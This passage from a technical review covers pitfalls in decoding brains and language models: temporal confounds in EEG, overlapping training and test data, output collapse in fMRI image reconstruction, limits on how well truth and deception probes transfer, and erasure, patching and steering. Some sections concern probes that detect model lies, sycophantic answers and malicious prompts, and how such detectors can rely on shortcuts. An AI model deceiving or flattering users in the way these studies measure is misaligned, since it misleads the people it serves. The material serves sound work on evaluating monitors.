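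The random-order session also had 40 blocks of 50 photographs, but each block mixed different kinds. Li and colleagues gave all the photographs in a block the same arbitrary label and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy was nearly perfect, even though the labels were unrelated to the pictures. In another test, they trained on five of the original participants and tested on the sixth, and accuracy fell to chance. That result is weaker evidence, because differences between heads and brains alone can make a classifier fail on a new person.

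Spampinato's group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo et al., 2020). They conceded that they had used unfiltered recordings and that slow drift had inflated the 82.9%. When they kept only activity between 55 and 95 Hz, the original network scored 21.8% and a newer one 48.8%. They argued that drift could hardly explain these scores, because activity this fast changes many times a second.

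They also tested their classifiers on the blank screens between blocks. A classifier that relies on drift should tend to label a blank screen as the kind of object shown just before or after it. The classifiers did so for 3.8% to 9.1% of the blank segments, compared with 5% expected by chance. Finally, they objected that Li and colleagues had recorded for more than 23 minutes without a reported break, against about 4 minutes per session in the original study. If the viewer stopped paying attention, the recording might contain little except drift.

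The table gives the best accuracy from each experiment. Chance is 2.5% throughout.

| Analysis | Order of photographs | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spampinato and others, as published | Blocks | Kind of object | 82.9% |
| Li and colleagues, unfiltered | Blocks | Kind of object | 100% |
| Li and colleagues, unfiltered | Random | Kind of object | 2.7% |
| Li and colleagues, unfiltered | Random | Arbitrary, one per block | Nearly 100% |
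| Palazzo and colleagues, filtered | Blocks | Kind of object | 48.8% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, filtered | Random | Kind of object | 3.0% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, filtered | Random | Arbitrary, one per block | 19.6% |

Filtering does not settle the matter, because the strength of fast activity can itself change slowly, for example as a person tenses up or relaxes. In Palazzo and colleagues' own random-order recordings, classifiers could still identify the block after filtering, but not the object. Palazzo and colleagues argue that the random order weakened the brain's response to each picture. They may be right, but no recording that separates the kind of object from the time it was shown supports the 48.8%. The blank-screen test counts in their favour, but a blank screen also changes the EEG, so a classifier trained on pictures might miss a drift that it would use while pictures are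 shown.

In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) tried to give classifiers the best chance of working on pictures shown in random order. The team, which overlaps with Li's, showed one man 40,000 photographs over ten sessions, with each photograph shown for two seconds and followed by a one-second pause. His average brain response to the onset of a picture was clear in all 100 runs, so he was evidently looking. The best of five classifiers reached 5.1% accuracy, while Spampinato's network reached 2.2%. So EEG contains some information about the kind of object, but the classifiers extracted far less of it from this man's recordings than the block design had suggested.

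Recording the training and test data in separate sessions does not remove the problem if both sessions present the classes in the same order. Ahmed and colleagues report that accuracy stays inflated in that case and drops to chance when the orders differ.

A decoder's mistakes can also expose the problem. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines a dataset in which people wrote all the examples of each letter in the same part of the session. The classifier often confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, as well as letters written with similar movements. If people wrote the letters in alphabetical order, they also wrote these neighbours close together in time.

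### Old pictures in new recordings

Random order does not help if the same picture appears in both the training and test sets. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined a public dataset in which ten people each saw 72 photographs, drawn from six categories, 72 times each. Of 19 papers that used the dataset, 18 had trained and tested their decoders on recordings of the same photographs. A decoder could therefore learn the typical response to each photograph and memorise its category, without learning anything that the photographs in that category have in common.

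Kilgallen and colleagues measured the effect by testing each trained model twice, once on new recordings of photographs used in training and once on recordings of photographs absent from training. They estimate that the published approach had overstated accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42%, and by more for the more accurate models. They then sorted the photographs into categories whose members had nothing meaningful in common. The models could decode these categories too, as long as the test used photographs from training.

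The effect of overlap between training and test sets depends on what they share. *CoupleFlow* (2026) compares two kinds of overlap in studies that use EEG to identify which of several voices a listener is attending to. Accuracy rose by at most 2.0 percentage points when the sets shared stories but not trials, and by 16.7 to 31.5 points when both sets contained excerpts from the same trial. The listener attends to the same side throughout a trial, so a decoder that can match a test excerpt to its trial can reuse the label it learned for that trial in training.

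### Shuffled sentences

The same error affected an influential comparison of brains with language models. Schrimpf and others (2021) tested how well the activations of 43 models predicted people's brain activity as they read or listened to the same text. Predicting brain activity in this way is called encoding, and it needs held-out data just as much as decoding does. OpenAI's GPT2-XL predicted best, and the researchers took this as evidence that the brain, too, is built to predict upcoming words.

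In the main dataset, people in a scanner read passages of three or four sentences. Schrimpf and others assigned sentences to the training or test set at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. fMRI signals recorded close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured how far this resemblance alone could go. They built a set of features that contains no language at all. Each sentence gets a list with one number for every sentence in the experiment. The number is largest for the sentence itself, smaller for its neighbours in the passage, and zero for sentences in other passages. With shuffled sentences, these timing features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. To find how much of GPT2-XL's success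 they could account for, the researchers computed

share = 1 − [R²(timing and GPT2-XL together) − R²(timing alone)] / R²(GPT2-XL alone)

The result was 81.5% in one of the dataset's two experiments and 62.7% in the other.

Subtracting a constant from every score would not correct for this bias, because the bias also changed which layers looked best. GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted brain activity best with shuffled sentences, but the middle layers did when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages. Across layers, the two sets of scores were negatively correlated (−0.93 and −0.76).

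*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to all three of Schrimpf's datasets. With shuffled data, GPT2-XL never did significantly better than the timing features. With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, the timing features necessarily scored zero, while GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity. Models that read only from left to right no longer had a consistent advantage over models that read in both directions, though both kinds still beat fixed word vectors that ignore context.

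In a review of an earlier draft, Nastase (*Open reviews*, 2025) agreed that nobody should shuffle data of this kind, but listed many studies from other groups that had held out continuous stretches or entire stories. Nastase also warned against rejecting a claim in general because it fails in these small datasets. For example, the link between how well a model predicts words and how well it matches the brain had also appeared in a study with about 100 people.

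The effect is smaller in more careful tests. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, held out continuous blocks and compared eight language models with controls, including random features with matched timing. In two datasets of recordings from inside the skull, 67 of 432 combinations of model, layer and measure passed. Many of these share participants and models, so the 67 are not independent findings.

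### A dataset with about 40 kinds of photograph

Held-out items can be new but still too similar to the training set. Shirakawa and colleagues examined two methods that produce realistic pictures from fMRI scans, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and the other, called Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both use linear regression to predict image features from the voxels, then pass the predictions to an image generator. Some of the features come from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Both teams had tested their methods on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains about 30,000 brain samples per person.

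Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP features of the photographs' captions and found about 40 clusters, most of which could be described by a single word, such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis". The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs and often closely resembled some of them, even in the layout of the scene.

The researchers then tested whether the predicted features could identify the right photograph. For each test scan, they compared the prediction with the true features of the test photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. The correct photograph was the best match in almost 0% of cases. The test is hard because so many candidates resemble the correct photograph. But features from an older image-recognition network did moderately well on it, so the scans contained more detail than the predicted CLIP features preserved.

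Next, they removed one cluster at a time from the training set. For instance, they decoded a skiing photograph with a regression trained without any scans of people looking at skiing. They compared its prediction with the average features of each of the 40 clusters and counted how often the right cluster was closest. Chance is 2.5%, but accuracy was often 0%, because the predictions landed in clusters that were still in the training set. A control with equally few training samples, but no missing cluster, was far more accurate.

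A more common measure hid this failure. In a pairwise test, the prediction has to be closer to the true photograph than to one other test photograph. Accuracy on this test often stayed above its chance level of 50% even with the cluster missing. A prediction for a skiing photograph might resemble surfing, say, and still be closer to skiing than to a giraffe. Shirakawa and colleagues give a formula for a test set with k equally common categories, where the decoder cannot tell photographs in the same category apart and picks the right one from different categories with probability q:

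pairwise accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

With q = 1, accuracy is 75% for two categories and almost 99% for 40, even though the decoder extracts only a photograph's category.

Both methods also did much worse on a second dataset, Deeprecon, whose test and training images belong to different categories. They turned even simple geometric shapes into realistic pictures of something else. An older method, which adjusts an image until its features match the predicted ones, worked on both datasets. The comparison may favour the older method somewhat, because it and Deeprecon both come from the laboratory that ran this study.

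Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures per scan and showed in their paper the one most similar to the photograph the person had seen. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test scans, which destroyed all information about what the person saw, and still obtained convincing pictures with the same procedure. If a generator produced one of 40 kinds of picture at random, five attempts would include the right kind about 12% of the time, which is enough to fill a figure from a few hundred test photographs. Brain-Diffuser's developers had not selected pictures in this way.

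### Why the predictions stay close to the training set

Shirakawa and colleagues trace the failure on new categories to a property of linear regression. Let each row of X be the brain pattern from one training scan, and the same row of Y the features of the photograph that the person saw. Ridge regression, which keeps the weights small with a penalty λ, has the solution

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. For a new brain pattern x, the predicted features are

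ŷ = Wᵀx = Yᵀm = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N, where m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

So every prediction is a weighted sum of the training photographs' features. The new brain pattern determines the weights but cannot add anything the training features lack.

Suppose there are three features, for fur, wings and water, and the training set contains only giraffes, with features (1, 0, 0), and aeroplanes, with features (0, 1, 0). Every prediction has the form (a, b, 0). Even if the person's brain responds strongly to a lake, the third number stays at zero, and the generator can only produce a mix of giraffe and aeroplane. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". Realistic pictures can make it hard to notice, and so can fluent prose if the decoder generates text.

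More training data of the same kind do not help a decoder work on new material. In a simulation, researchers kept the number of training samples fixed and varied how many clusters they came from. The regression never identified a new cluster when it was trained on only a few, but with enough clusters it identified new ones as reliably as familiar ones. The number of clusters required grew only in proportion to the number of features, so a training set needs enough variety for the regression to learn each feature and combine them, but it does not have to include every possible combination of features.

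The derivation assumes that every feature's regression uses the same voxels. If researchers select different voxels for each feature, the predictions can vary more independently. Nonlinear decoders can also have the problem, and Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that the flexibility of these decoders may make it worse.

An ordinary probe predicts a single number, such as a score for truth, so its output can't collapse in this way. But it has a related limit on the input side. The weights of a ridge probe are themselves a weighted sum of the training activations:

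w = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_N h_N

A probe is usually trained on activations with their average subtracted. It then gives no weight to any direction along which the training activations did not vary. If the model represents the variable along such a direction for a new kind of prompt, the probe will miss it.

### Near-copies among prompts

Researchers can repeat the EEG mistake with text in several ways. Suppose a researcher has 25 honest and 25 deceptive conversations of 200 tokens each, takes the activation at every token, and splits the 10,000 activations at random. Nearly every conversation will then be in both the training and the test set. Each activation contains traces of the earlier conversation, so a probe can identify a conversation by its topic and assign the label it learned for that conversation, as an EEG decoder does with a trial. The researcher has only 50 independent examples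 and has to split them by conversation.

Templates and paraphrases create subtler copies. If a dataset contains "The city of Paris is in France" and a reworded version, both belong on the same side of the split. A stricter test holds out every statement about Paris, and an even stricter one holds out every statement with the pattern "The city of … is in …".

In one respect the problem is worse in language models than in brains, because two prompts with the same opening normally have identical activations throughout that opening. Later text cannot affect those activations. If all the deceptive prompts begin with one instruction and all the honest ones with another, the test data for a probe on those tokens will exactly duplicate its training data, and the probe can score 100%. It is unclear how much this kind of overlap inflates published scores.

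### Truth probes and the word "not"

Narrow training sets have caused clearer failures. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to separate true from false statements failed on statements with "not" added. In statements without "not", truth coincides with whether the words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. A probe can use either property, and only a change like negation makes the two differ.

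*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that a probe's performance on unfamiliar material depends on the layer it is trained on. A probe trained on simple factual statements was almost perfect on new statements of that kind from layer 4 onward. On negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked false statements above true ones in nearly every comparison. This would be expected if the early layers associate "Paris" with "France" but have not yet combined that association with the "not". In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data handled negation well. A researcher who tested only on simple statements would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

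### How well probes transfer

Recent measurements of how well probes transfer to new datasets vary widely. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested probes for truthfulness on several question-answering datasets and found that most failed on datasets other than their own. Most pairs of probes also had weight vectors with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the paper argues from this that language models have no universal representation of truth.

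Other decoders transfer better. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a probe to predict, partway through a model's reasoning, whether its answer will be correct. A probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, did almost as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction lost slightly more. Both datasets are mathematical, so this is a change of difficulty more than of subject. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports good transfer between sets of factual statements. Decoders trained on word definitions, which cover many topics, transferred especially well, and those trained on the locations of cities did less well. This fits Shirakawa's finding about variety. However, the paper reports the best score among the decoders tested for each model and pair of datasets, so its figures are probably somewhat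 too high.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the language model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness probes on three datasets and measured how far they beat a baseline of always guessing the more common label. In a Llama model, the average advantage was 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and 15.2 points on the other two, so the probes kept about 81% of it. In a Gemma model, the probes fell below the baseline on the other datasets, by more than half of their original advantage. Probes on a Qwen model had a smaller advantage within a dataset than those on Gemma, and it also disappeared on the other datasets. A good score on one dataset was therefore a poor guide to which model's probes would transfer.

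For lies, the most detailed measurements come from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which used five types of statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one type in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC above 0.95 on that type and transferred well to the others.

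Probes trained on the five ordinary types did much worse on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. For the first, which covered sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model a science or maths question, then asked it again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured another answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement would violate the user's expectation, and labelled the true statements as lies.

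It is debatable whether a true statement made in defiance of a role-playing instruction is a lie, but the dataset does separate truth from what the user expects. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that the probe was partly tracking plain truth, which the role-playing dataset's labels reverse.

Ying and colleagues also question the use of cosine similarity to compare probes. Activations vary mainly along a small number of directions, and weights along the others can make two probes look unrelated when they behave alike. They propose

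similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success is not surprising. But the comparison does show that nearly perpendicular weight vectors are weak evidence that a model represents truth separately for each task.

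### Leaving out a whole dataset

The usual remedy is to train on every dataset but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) did this with probes that detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. When they split the prompts at random, AUROC was 0.998 and accuracy was above 99%. When they left out whole datasets, the five types of probe had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92 and accuracies between 77% and 81%.

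A dataset can play the same role as a block in the EEG experiment. If it contains only malicious prompts, a probe can predict the label from the dataset's style or formatting alone. Leaving the dataset out of training removes this cue and gives a much better estimate of how the probe will perform on prompts from a new source. The precision of that estimate depends more on the number of datasets (29) than on the number of prompts (168,440). David and colleagues found that scores varied greatly with the dataset they left out, so an average can hide a source on which the probe is useless. The analysis also becomes circular again if the left-out dataset is used to choose the layer or threshold.

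A low score on a new dataset can have several causes. The probe may have relied on a shortcut that the new dataset lacks, the new dataset may define "malicious" differently, or the probe may rank prompts well but have its threshold in the wrong place. Comparing AUROC with accuracy helps identify a misplaced threshold.

A high score also doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the datasets may all share it. If every deception dataset includes an instruction to lie, a probe can pass every round by detecting that instruction. Garg's transfer test can expose some of these shortcuts by putting a decoder trained on wording alone through the same change of dataset. Datasets built to break a particular correlation, like the one in which true statements count as lies, can expose others.

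Failure to transfer also doesn't rule out a general direction. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that the model has general truth directions, which training on a single dataset fails to find.

That conclusion may not follow, because a joint probe can succeed without any shared representation. Suppose direction u separates honest from dishonest answers in one dataset and is constant in another, while v does the reverse. A probe with weights u + v will classify both datasets perfectly, even though no single direction separates the answers in both. It would fail on a third dataset that uses neither direction. A stronger test is to train on several types of truth and test on another. Ying and colleagues trained on the ordinary statements, without the ethical ones, and tested on sycophantic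 lies. The AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model, 0.59 for a smaller one, and 0.74 for the versions that had not yet had chat training. They conclude that, even for those versions, detecting sycophantic lies reliably probably requires including examples of them in the training set.

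## Does the system use the information that the decoder finds?

A decoder can avoid every error described so far and still detect information that has no effect on what the system does. For example, a language model's activations might contain the tense of a sentence in a form that no later layer uses. Researchers can look for evidence of use by comparing the decoder's output with behaviour, or by changing the activity and observing the effect, but both approaches can mislead.

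### The best case for the decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reject the "decoder's dictum", but first they reconstruct the best argument for it:

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from a pattern of activity, the pattern contains information about the difference.
2. If neurons represent something in a code, a decoder must be able to recover it, because other neurons have to.
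3. To represent something, activity must carry the information in a format that other neurons can use. The retina's signals contain the information needed to recognise a cat, but not in such a format.
4. Neurons roughly add up weighted inputs, so success with a linear classifier suggests that the format is usable, which is good evidence that the activity represents the information.

Ritchie and colleagues deny that a linear classifier can stand in for a neuron in this way. The classifier can combine thousands of voxels in whatever proportions best separate the conditions, but nothing guarantees that any neuron uses similar proportions.

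Primary visual cortex represents tilt, but researchers disagree about why classifiers can decode tilt from fMRI signals there. A voxel may contain more cells that prefer one tilt than another. The signal may also come from broader biases in the region's map of the visual field, or from responses to the edges of the striped patterns. A decoder can therefore succeed by using a by-product, even in a region that represents the variable.

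High decoding accuracy doesn't show that a brain area uses the information. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study that classified motion with 86% accuracy in primary visual cortex but 65% in V5, the area that specialises in motion. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that information is absent. In macaques, fMRI decoding failed to identify individual faces in areas where single-neuron recordings show that face identity is strongly represented.

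A decoder can also succeed with the wrong description of the code. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. This worked because the two systems map systematically onto each other, so successful decoding could not show which one was in use.

Some of these objections are weaker for language models. A probe works on the exact numbers that the next layer receives, so its accuracy cannot depend on how a scanner samples tissue. But a probe's weights, like a brain decoder's, are fitted to extract the information, whereas the next layer's weights are fixed. If those fixed weights do not pick up the direction that the probe uses, the probe can be perfectly accurate even though the next layer does not pass the information on.

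### Comparing decoding with behaviour

One sign that the brain uses the information in a region is that decoding from that region fails when the person makes a mistake. In 2007, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher scanned people while they judged the shapes of objects. The researchers could decode shape category from early visual cortex whether or not the person answered correctly. They could decode it from the lateral occipital complex, a later region involved in recognising objects, only when the answer was correct.

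This suggests that the later region's activity guides the answer more directly. The early information can still be useful, since the later region gets most of its input from early visual cortex. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that a region's activity can predict behaviour even if the brain has to convert the information into another format before using it.

Ritchie and colleagues prefer to test a specific model of how people make the judgement. If a classifier's boundary resembles the one a person uses, people should respond faster to stimuli that evoke brain activity far from it, because those cases are easier. Carlson and Ritchie found this pattern in two studies. If the classifier were exploiting an irrelevant difference, it isn't obvious why it would predict reaction times, though Ritchie and colleagues don't regard the result as conclusive.

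Lesions and stimulation provide more direct evidence, as experiments on area V5 in monkeys show. In 1988 Newsome and Paré damaged small parts of V5. The animals then needed a much stronger motion signal to judge its direction, while their sensitivity to contrast hardly changed. Two years later, Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated V5 cells that preferred one direction of motion, and the monkeys' judgements shifted toward that direction. These experiments show that V5 contributes to judgements of motion, regardless of how accurately a decoder can read motion from it. But the monkeys with lesions largely recovered within weeks, so a researcher who tested them later might have concluded that V5 was unimportant.

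### Why large weights can fall on noise

Researchers have to find the right activity before they can change it, and a decoder's weights are a poor guide to where it is, as the earlier example of two voxels showed. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine a surgeon who uses a map of such weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon could damage tissue the patient needs and spare tissue that has nothing to do with the function.

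In one of their examples, two channels record brain activity while a person imagines moving either the left or the right hand. The average in channel 1 is +1.5 for one hand and −1.5 for the other. The average in channel 2 is zero for both, so by itself it says nothing about the hand. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, and a covariance of −0.30, which means that when noise raises one channel it tends to lower the other. The best linear classifier uses

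score = x₁ + 2x₂

Channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1. Adding 2x₂ leaves the difference between the hands unchanged but reduces the noise variance to 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42, so accuracy rises from about 93% to 99%.

To find where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data:

a = Σw / Var(w · x)

Here w holds the weights, Σ is the covariance matrix, and a shows how strongly the decoded signal appears in each channel. The matrix must include the variation between the hands as well as the noise, so the variance of channel 1 is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. Leaving out the division, which affects both channels equally, gives

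channel 1: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

channel 2: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The correction assigns the whole signal to channel 1. Without it, weights are interpretable only if the channels are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the correction to recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. The paper compares only the size of the corrected values, because their sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled.

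The numbers in a language model's activation are correlated too. For a single probe, Σw is the covariance between each number and the probe's score. Replacing the score with the true label gives a vector proportional to the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Researchers often get a direction either by fitting a logistic regression or by subtracting one class average from the other. Logistic regression weights are fitted to separate the classes as well as possible, and they cancel noise where that helps. The difference of averages shows how the activation changes with the label, so it is usually the better choice for adding or removing a concept.

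Marks and Tegmark found that directions from class averages influenced a model's judgements of truth more than directions from logistic regression did, although both classified statements about equally well. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) also compares probe weights with class averages and directly optimised vectors, because a direction that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may not be the best one for steering it.

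The difference of averages has its own weakness, because it includes everything that differs between the classes, such as opinions of the food in Klein's restaurant reviews.

### Erasing a direction

If a model uses some information, removing it should change the model's behaviour. To remove a direction w from an activation h, researchers subtract the component of h along it:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

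In 2021 Elazar and others trained a probe to decode a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations. They removed the direction the probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer decode the property. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Removing part of speech harmed the predictions far more than removing the same number of random directions. Removing phrase boundaries made little difference, although probes could decode them well. Across properties, how well probes could decode a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

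Other erasure studies have given positive results. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews work in which researchers erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural from BERT's activations, then measured how often the model still predicted the right verb form. The review counts such experiments as preliminary evidence that language models represent grammar.

But erasure can remove too little or too much. In 2022 Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that this is likely even under favourable conditions, because a probe tends to use features other than the concept itself. A version of the two-voxel example, with two numbers from an activation, shows how this happens. Suppose

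x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

where s is the concept and d is something unrelated that the model needs. The best probe computes x₁ − x₂ = s, so its direction is (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves both numbers equal to d + s/2. Half of the concept is still there, and some of it is now in x₂, which contained none before. A second round of probing finds the direction (1, 1), and removing this leaves two zeros. The concept is finally gone, but so is d, and any change in behaviour might be due to the loss of d.

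Removing the direction between the class averages works better here. Only x₁ changes with s, so that direction is (1, 0), and removing it deletes s in one step while keeping d in x₂. In 2023 Belrose and others proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the class averages are equal, and they derived the smallest edit that makes them equal. After this edit, a later layer could still use nonlinear traces of the concept.

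These problems make negative results hard to interpret. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear probes could detect whether a Sudoku grid broke a rule and whether a maze path was valid. But removing a probe's direction from the activations affected performance about as little as removing a random one. The network may not use this information, or it may use copies that the edit left behind. Training a new probe on the edited activations would help distinguish these explanations.

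A probe's accuracy may also not show where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe told different tasks apart with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. The probe could do this from superficial differences, such as the words each task used for its answers. The study's intervention, however, had its largest single-layer effect at layer 5.

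### Patching through a route the model does not use

Researchers can also replace information instead of removing it. In subspace patching, they run the model on two prompts, then replace the part of the first run's activation that lies along a chosen direction with the same part from the second run. If the first run's answer changes to match the second prompt, the direction seems to carry the relevant information.

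In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that this inference can fail. Consider a small network that turns an input x into three numbers and then computes an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input x, and only h₃ carries x to the output. The first number, h₁, tracks x but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, is always zero, although changing it would affect the output.

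Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher replaces the component of h along (1, 1, 0) with its value from a run where the input is 5. This changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. That is the output an input of 5 would produce, but the patch does not change h₃. It uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, which plays no part in the network's normal operation.

Makelov and others found examples of this in GPT-2, including in a task where the model must choose the right name to complete a sentence. To test for the illusion, they drop the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. In the small network, this leaves (0, 1, 0), and patching along it changes nothing because h₂ is zero in both runs.

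Wu and others replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They blamed the illusions seen in practice on how Makelov and others had trained and evaluated their directions. If Wu and others are right, failing the test doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The example still suggests that it is useful to compare patched activations with ordinary ones, because the patch set h₂ to 2, a value that no input could produce. Electrical stimulation of the brain has the same weakness, because it can make cells fire in combinations that never occur naturally.

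### Steering without decoding, and decoding without steering

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Successful steering shows that the vector affects behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model, using four methods at five layers, and compared them with features from sparse autoencoders. The feature for a vector's concept was among the vector's 20 closest matches at most 0.4% of the time. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. These results depend on how well the features capture the concepts, which is uncertain.

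*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors. A function vector is a model's average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, minus its average activation on prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a new prompt can make the model perform the task. Nadaf made these vectors for 12 tasks in each of six models and compared steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to earlier activations. The lens counted as successful on an example if the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens in an unsteered run.

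Steering and the lens both exceeded 10% accuracy in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Only steering did in 10, and only the lens did in 3. A more flexible decoder, checked against a control task, found the answer in five of the 10 cases where only steering had succeeded, so in those five the lens failed because of its own limits.

The other five cases are less certain than they look. The paper's clearest example of steering without decoding is naming capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1, one of the cases that the flexible decoder later resolved. Steering reached 88% accuracy, while the lens found the right capital at most 5.6% of the time without steering and 7.8% with it. But at the last layer, the lens gives the model's own scores for the next token, so a model that usually names the right capital must give it a high score at some point. Nadaf counted steering as successful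 if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens but scored the lens on only one token, so the lens may have missed answers that came slightly later. This difference in scoring could also affect the unresolved cases.

Another reason for caution is that Nadaf reports the best steering accuracy across all layers and strengths, which tends to inflate it. The paper's counts of steering without decoding are also inconsistent, with 10 cases in one table and 14 in another. Elsewhere in the paper, one of the 10 has an average steering accuracy of 8.5%, which is below the 10% threshold.

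Nadaf's results on the vectors themselves are more convincing. The lens returned mostly unrelated word fragments when applied directly to vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. This makes sense if a function vector carries something like an instruction to "give the past tense", because a decoder that looks for the answer will miss the instruction.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports the opposite case, decoding without steering. It tested a Gemma model for the realisation effect, which is people's tendency to take different risks depending on whether a loss is final or only on paper. A linear decoder could read the relevant information from the residual stream, but steering with it failed to control the model's choices. The paper notes that this may be specific to Gemma, to the effect, or to tasks with numerical answers. The result doesn't contradict Nadaf's finding that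 decoding without steering is rare, because a trained probe can find many kinds of information that the logit lens cannot.

### A model that always answers yes

Sometimes information seems unused only because researchers look at the final answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small Qwen3 model a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The rest differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually one that reversed its meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right half the time. But a linear probe, tested on forms of argument not in its training set, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

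The researchers then looked at the scores that the model gave to its two possible answers:

margin = score for "YES" − score for "NO"

When the model has to choose between the two, it answers "YES" if the margin is above zero, which it was in all 1,200 cases. But the margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the output, and a badly placed threshold kept it from affecting the answer. When the researchers used other forms of argument to choose a new threshold, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because it centred the margins around zero.

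Comparing a probe with the margin can therefore distinguish between explanations for an uninformative answer. If the margin ranks the cases well, the problem is the threshold. If only the probe ranks them well, the model has information that its output doesn't reflect. If neither does, the information may not be there. In a task that tracks an ant's position over four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the margin, so there was little information to find. With two or three moves, the values were 0.70 and 0.59. For logical validity in a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead over the margin shrank to 0.008.

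The probe partly detected plausibility rather than validity. Its AUROC was still 0.817 after the researchers removed the premises, although validity can't be judged without them. There is better evidence that it detected validity when the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but swapped their roles. The AUROC was then 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) adds causal evidence that models mix the two, since steering a model along its plausibility direction biased its judgements of validity.

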